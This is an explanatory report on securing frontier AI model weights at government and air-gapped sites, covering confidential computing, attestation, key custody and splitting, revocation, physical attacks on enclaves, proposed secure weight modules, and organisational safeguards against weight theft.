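1. The developer encrypts the weights and writes a release policy listing the program, hardware and settings it approves. It sends the encrypted weights and the program to the site, and loads the key and the policy into a key service there.
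2. The host's staff start the program in a confidential virtual machine, a walled-off part of the computer whose memory the processor keeps encrypted. Even the host's operating system can't read that memory.
3. A checking service sends the machine a fresh random number. The machine returns a report, signed with keys built into its chips, that contains the number and a fingerprint of the running software. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint.
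4. The checking service compares the report with the policy. Because the random number is new each time, an attacker can't pass the check by replaying an old report.
5. If everything matches, the key service sends the key over an encrypted channel that ends inside the virtual machine.
6. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering questions.

Steps 3 and 4, called attestation, establish which program is running but not whether it is safe. A program that can read the weights could also send them elsewhere, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic want both the developer and the host to be able to inspect its source code. Each side should also be able to build the program independently and get an identical file, since anyone who builds it alone could secretly add code. The staff of a classified site also have reason to insist on these checks, because the program reads their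 analysts' prompts.

The protection also has to cover the AI chips, which do most of the computing. Some recent chips can decrypt the weights in their own protected memory. Others rely on the main processor to shield them, an approach that Pattern Labs and Anthropic say is imperfect. Their paper does not cover the links between AI chips, an important omission for a frontier model that has to run on a dozen or more chips.

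Confidential computing mainly reduces the risk from a host's administrators and from hackers who take over their accounts. In the earlier example, 20 people could each copy the weights, which created a 2.0% annual risk. If confidential computing left only four people able to copy them, the risk would fall to 0.4%.

Confidential computing slows a system only slightly. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* puts performance at 98% of an unprotected system's, though NVIDIA sells the technology. The loss of flexibility probably matters more to an agency. Its staff can't use normal debugging tools on the protected program, and every software update needs a new fingerprint and policy entry. No published agreement for a government copy requires confidential computing.

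### Who should hold the key at an isolated site

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three places to run the key service. The cloud provider can run it, which is most convenient, but anyone who takes over the right administrator account can rewrite the policy and decrypt the weights. The developer can run it on its own machine, but an air-gapped site can't reach that machine. The third option is to run it inside the protected environment, so the key never leaves. RAND's standards for SL4 and SL5 effectively require this, but it is hard to build, partly because some protected environments have no permanent storage and would lose the key when they shut down.

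NVIDIA's design puts the key service on the customer's premises, under the developer's policy. This works behind an air gap, but it makes the key service's administrator very powerful. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key administrator among the dangers the design does not stop. By default, the design keeps that role separate from running the machines. At a government site, the agency's security office could hold the key while a contractor ran the servers.

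Splitting the key would protect it better, because no single person could then release it. The developer generates a random string R as long as the key K and computes K ⊕ R, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ and 0 elsewhere. If K is 1011 and R is 0110, then K ⊕ R is 1101. R and K ⊕ R are the two shares. Combining them restores K, but someone with only one share learns nothing about K. The agency's security office could hold one share and a cleared employee of the developer the other, and both would have to take part whenever the site loaded the model. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest switching the key service off between loadings, which would suit a site that rarely restarts its servers.

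The Pentagon would probably reject that division, since a developer could disable the model by withholding its share after a restart. The White House's June memorandum directs agencies to prevent that kind of dependence. Two government offices could hold the shares instead. The developer would lose its veto over use but keep the protection against a single corrupt administrator, which matters more for preventing theft.

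#### Revocation behind an air gap

A developer can withdraw permission from a connected site by no longer approving it. Google Cloud uses this method for the connected version of its on-premises Gemini service, which exchanges a constant signal with Google over the internet. If the signal stops for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines that hold the model shut down until the signal returns.

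An air-gapped site can't exchange that signal, so the developer can't revoke a key once it is inside. The developer can withhold the next version and the next key, but the installed model keeps running. The developer could issue keys that expire, say after 90 days, and send each renewal on a drive. But if it cut off the site the day after a renewal, the model would still run for another 89 days. The machine would also need a clock that the host couldn't set back, and a lost or late drive would shut down a model that people may depend on during an operation.

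Isolation also makes it slower to revoke trust in faulty chips and software. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a checking service that suits air-gapped systems because it runs on the customer's premises and stores copies of the reference data locally. Those copies are only as recent as the last delivery, so if a site received updates monthly, its checks could keep accepting a faulty component for weeks after NVIDIA withdrew approval. Similarly, Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could use a retired version of the approved program with a known flaw to get at the weights, unless someone has removed that version from the release policy.

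Revoking a key stops future use of the encrypted copy. It does nothing about weights that someone has already decrypted and taken.

### Products for on-premises frontier models

Google has gone furthest in selling a closed frontier model this way. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* reports that Gemini became generally available in an air-gapped configuration, with three Singapore government bodies among the early users. Google Cloud announced the on-premises service together with NVIDIA's confidential computing. Google's detailed public description covers the connected version, which requires confidential computing. The customer must buy one exact hardware configuration, give Google the hardware's identification numbers and let a Google technician install the software.

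Driggers, of the cloud company Cirrascale, says that Gemini stays in memory and never goes on a hard drive, and that the machine turns itself off if anyone tampers with it, according to a trade report reposted on longform.social. This is a supplier's sales description, and the shutdown works only if the machine's sensors detect the tampering.

Other developers are following. NVIDIA announced in May 2026 that SpaceXAI would bring its latest models to customers' premises on Dell hardware, with confidential computing protecting the weights. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reported a similar move by Anthropic on 2 December. Anthropic has worked on the problem since at least June 2025, when it published a design with Pattern Labs. A year later, Gekker and colleagues reported that Anthropic was working with Amazon, and OpenAI with Microsoft,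 to bring confidential computing into production. None of these companies appears to have said whether its models on US classified networks run this way. If Claude Gov does, Amazon's administrators may be unable to read the weights on Amazon's own machines.

Chipmakers' attestation reports still lack a common format, which makes it harder for a developer to supply several kinds of site. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one attempt to fill part of this gap, the Weight Custody Manifest from the company OPAQUE. The manifest's public demonstration uses made-up evidence instead of reports from real chips, so it shows how the rules would work but not whether they hold on actual machines.

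### What a hostile person at the machine can do

Confidential computing is much weaker against someone who can open the server. In late 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix used cheap, widely available electronics to defeat the protected environments of all three major chipmakers, Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the attack as low in complexity, though the attacker also needs control of the machine's operating system.

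The researchers could also extract the keys that sign attestation reports, according to SC Media. An attacker with a signing key could forge a report describing a secure machine, and a key service would then release the weights' decryption key to a machine the attacker controls. Moving the key service to a safer building would not help, because it would still accept the forged report. The service could limit the damage by accepting reports only from individual machines that the developer has registered and whose locations it knows.

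Intel and AMD said their protections weren't meant to stop physical attacks of this kind, and they planned no fixes. RAND's conditions for SL4, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic list them, include protection against physical attacks. Current commercial hardware therefore doesn't meet SL4 by itself, even if a product's description says it protects weights.

Confidential computing adds more protection in a classified machine room, where the host can limit who enters and search them for tools. The host can also assign hardware repairs and control of the software to different staff, so that a thief would need two accomplices, or one accomplice and a successful hack. Confidential computing adds much less protection if the host's own managers order the extraction, because they can send in whichever staff and equipment they like. The same is true if a state captures a rack in the field, since it has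 the same freedom and plenty of time, unless the rack lost power and the keys were stored elsewhere.

### Secure weight modules

Gekker and colleagues propose a secure weight module, a version of the sealed device in RAND's SL5 benchmark, for sites where a top intelligence service is the likely thief. The module would take in text and return answers, and it would have no command for reading the weights.

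Banks and certificate authorities already protect encryption keys with a similar device, called a hardware security module, which can sign a document with a key without revealing the key. A secure weight module would be harder to build because it would need the equivalent of a full AI chip and a great deal of memory inside its sealed enclosure, whereas a hardware security module performs a few simple operations on a small secret.

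Confidential computing relies on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights. A proposed hardware module would have no operating system, drivers or general-purpose commands, and its chip could perform only the operations needed to run a model. The weights would go into write-once storage, and fixed circuits would separate them from the area that handles questions and answers. A separate monitor would watch for invalid operations, and the casing would erase the secrets inside if it detected an intrusion. Because the design would be much simpler than an ordinary AI chip, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that parts of it behave as intended.

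Gekker and colleagues cite leading firms' estimates that tamper resistance against state attackers would take 18 months to four years to develop. Counting from July 2026, when they published the agenda, this one component would be ready between early 2028 and mid-2030. They say the complete module is likely several years from production.

Even a perfect module would leave distillation possible, since every answer reveals something about the model. The designers could have the module return only final answers, without the model's reasoning or word probabilities, and watch for suspicious patterns of questions. But analysts would then lose information that helps them check how the model reached a conclusion. Agencies would also be unable to retrain the model themselves if the module could only run it. The loss of speed would be a smaller drawback, with a target of under 10%.

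### Organisational measures

The measures below need no new hardware. The last column covers what companies and agencies have published, and classified contracts may go further.

| Measure | Risk it reduces | Cost to the user | Known agreement that requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several agencies share one site | Insiders and break-ins at additional hosts | Competition for computing time; one outage affects everyone | None, though three laboratories share o3 on Venado |
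| Cloud instead of field devices | Capture and physical tampering | No model when the connection fails | OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon |
| An older or smaller model | A thief's gain from the file | Weaker answers on hard tasks | None |
| An inventory of copies | Theft of forgotten backups and old versions | Staff time, and a sensitive list to protect | None |
| Two-person handling of drives | Copying or substitution during delivery | Slower updates | None |
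| Joint incident reporting | Thefts that the developer never hears about | The host has to disclose its failures | None |
| Witnessed deletion | Theft of copies that nobody uses | No old version to fall back on | None |

Sharing a site between agencies extends RAND's advice to centralise copies. If five separate sites each had a 1% annual risk of theft, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 4.9%. A single shared site would be safer even if its extra users and connections doubled its risk to 2%. Sharing can't eliminate every extra copy, because the Secret and Top Secret networks can't share a machine, and an agency with unusually sensitive questions may refuse to send them to another agency's building.

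OpenAI said it keeps its models in the cloud to prevent their use in fully autonomous weapons, but this rule also helps protect the weights by keeping them in guarded buildings. It is the only measure in the table that a published agreement clearly requires. Military units could keep a small open model on their own devices for routine work, such as translation, when they lose their connection.

#### Choosing a less sensitive model

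For many tasks, an agency can avoid the theft problem by using an open model instead of hosting a developer's best model. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a product that lets US agencies run NVIDIA's open Nemotron models on isolated systems, train them on their own data and own the resulting weights. Only the retrained version would need protection, and only if the agency's data included secrets.

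Google already offers on-premises customers less than its strongest model. Its connected on-premises service lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, from one of its smaller and faster model lines, and Techzine's *Dell announces AI Factory expansions at Dell Technologies World* identifies the newer models for Dell's servers as Gemini 3 Flash. Size and cost may explain this better than security does. Agencies that need the best available model for cyber defence or weapons research can't accept a weaker one. It would be sensible to give most staff a smaller model and keep the strongest one at a few well-guarded sites.

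#### Tracking and moving copies

An inventory should list each copy's version, host, machines, backups and encryption key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an insecure backup can defeat the protection confidential computing gives the running model. They also advise against protecting too many copies with the same key. If each site had its own key, a thief who obtained one key could not use it to decrypt the copies at other sites, and the list of keys would double as a list of sites. Parts of the inventory would probably be classified, so the developer would need someone with a clearance to maintain it.

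In *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, Google Cloud tells customers with isolated sites to carry the software in on a device such as an external hard drive or thumb drive, and to compare a checksum, a short fingerprint of the files, after delivery. A checksum shows whether someone altered the files but not whether someone copied them. Encrypting the files makes a copy unreadable to a thief, as long as the key travels separately.

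When a drive is used to move weights, two people, ideally one from the developer and one from the host, should stay with it from loading to unloading and sign for its destruction or return. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of working for a thief, the chance that both did would be one in a million, unless the same intelligence service had recruited both. OpenAI came close to this arrangement when it sent the o3 weights to Los Alamos with a representative and armed guards, but no published rule required it.

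#### Reporting a suspected theft

The experts in Gekker and colleagues' paper ranked sharing incident information and threat intelligence as the field's second most important task. Existing security incident response plans still largely omit model theft. The paper recommends rehearsing the response to a theft with both the developer and the organisation that runs the model, and deciding beforehand who may shut down which systems.

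The agreement for a government copy could list the events that the host must report to a cleared contact at the developer, and set a deadline for reporting them. Obvious candidates are a missing drive, an unexplained attestation failure, or an unusually large transfer from a machine that holds weights. Allowing a short delay for counterintelligence, with the approval of a named senior official, would be a reasonable concession to get the rule adopted.

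Confidential computing makes a suspected break-in harder to investigate, because it keeps both administrators and the security team from reading a machine's memory. The team may be unable to tell whether an intruder got inside. Gekker and colleagues list this uncertainty among the obstacles to real deployments. The key service's logs become especially valuable, because they record each time a machine received the key.

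#### Proving that a copy is gone

A deletion clause in future agreements would settle the question left open when Claude was removed from defence networks. Encryption makes such a clause much easier to carry out. If every stored copy at a site depends on one key, destroying that key makes them all unreadable, including forgotten backups. A witness can watch staff erase the key, shut down the machines that have it in memory and then destroy the listed drives.

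The witness can't rule out that someone copied the key or the decrypted weights earlier. A key that never left protected hardware gives much better assurance than one an administrator once typed in. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that a thief may store encrypted weights in the hope of decrypting them later. An ordinary frontier model loses value as free models catch up, but a model trained on classified files stays valuable far longer, so its drives need to be physically destroyed even after the key is gone.
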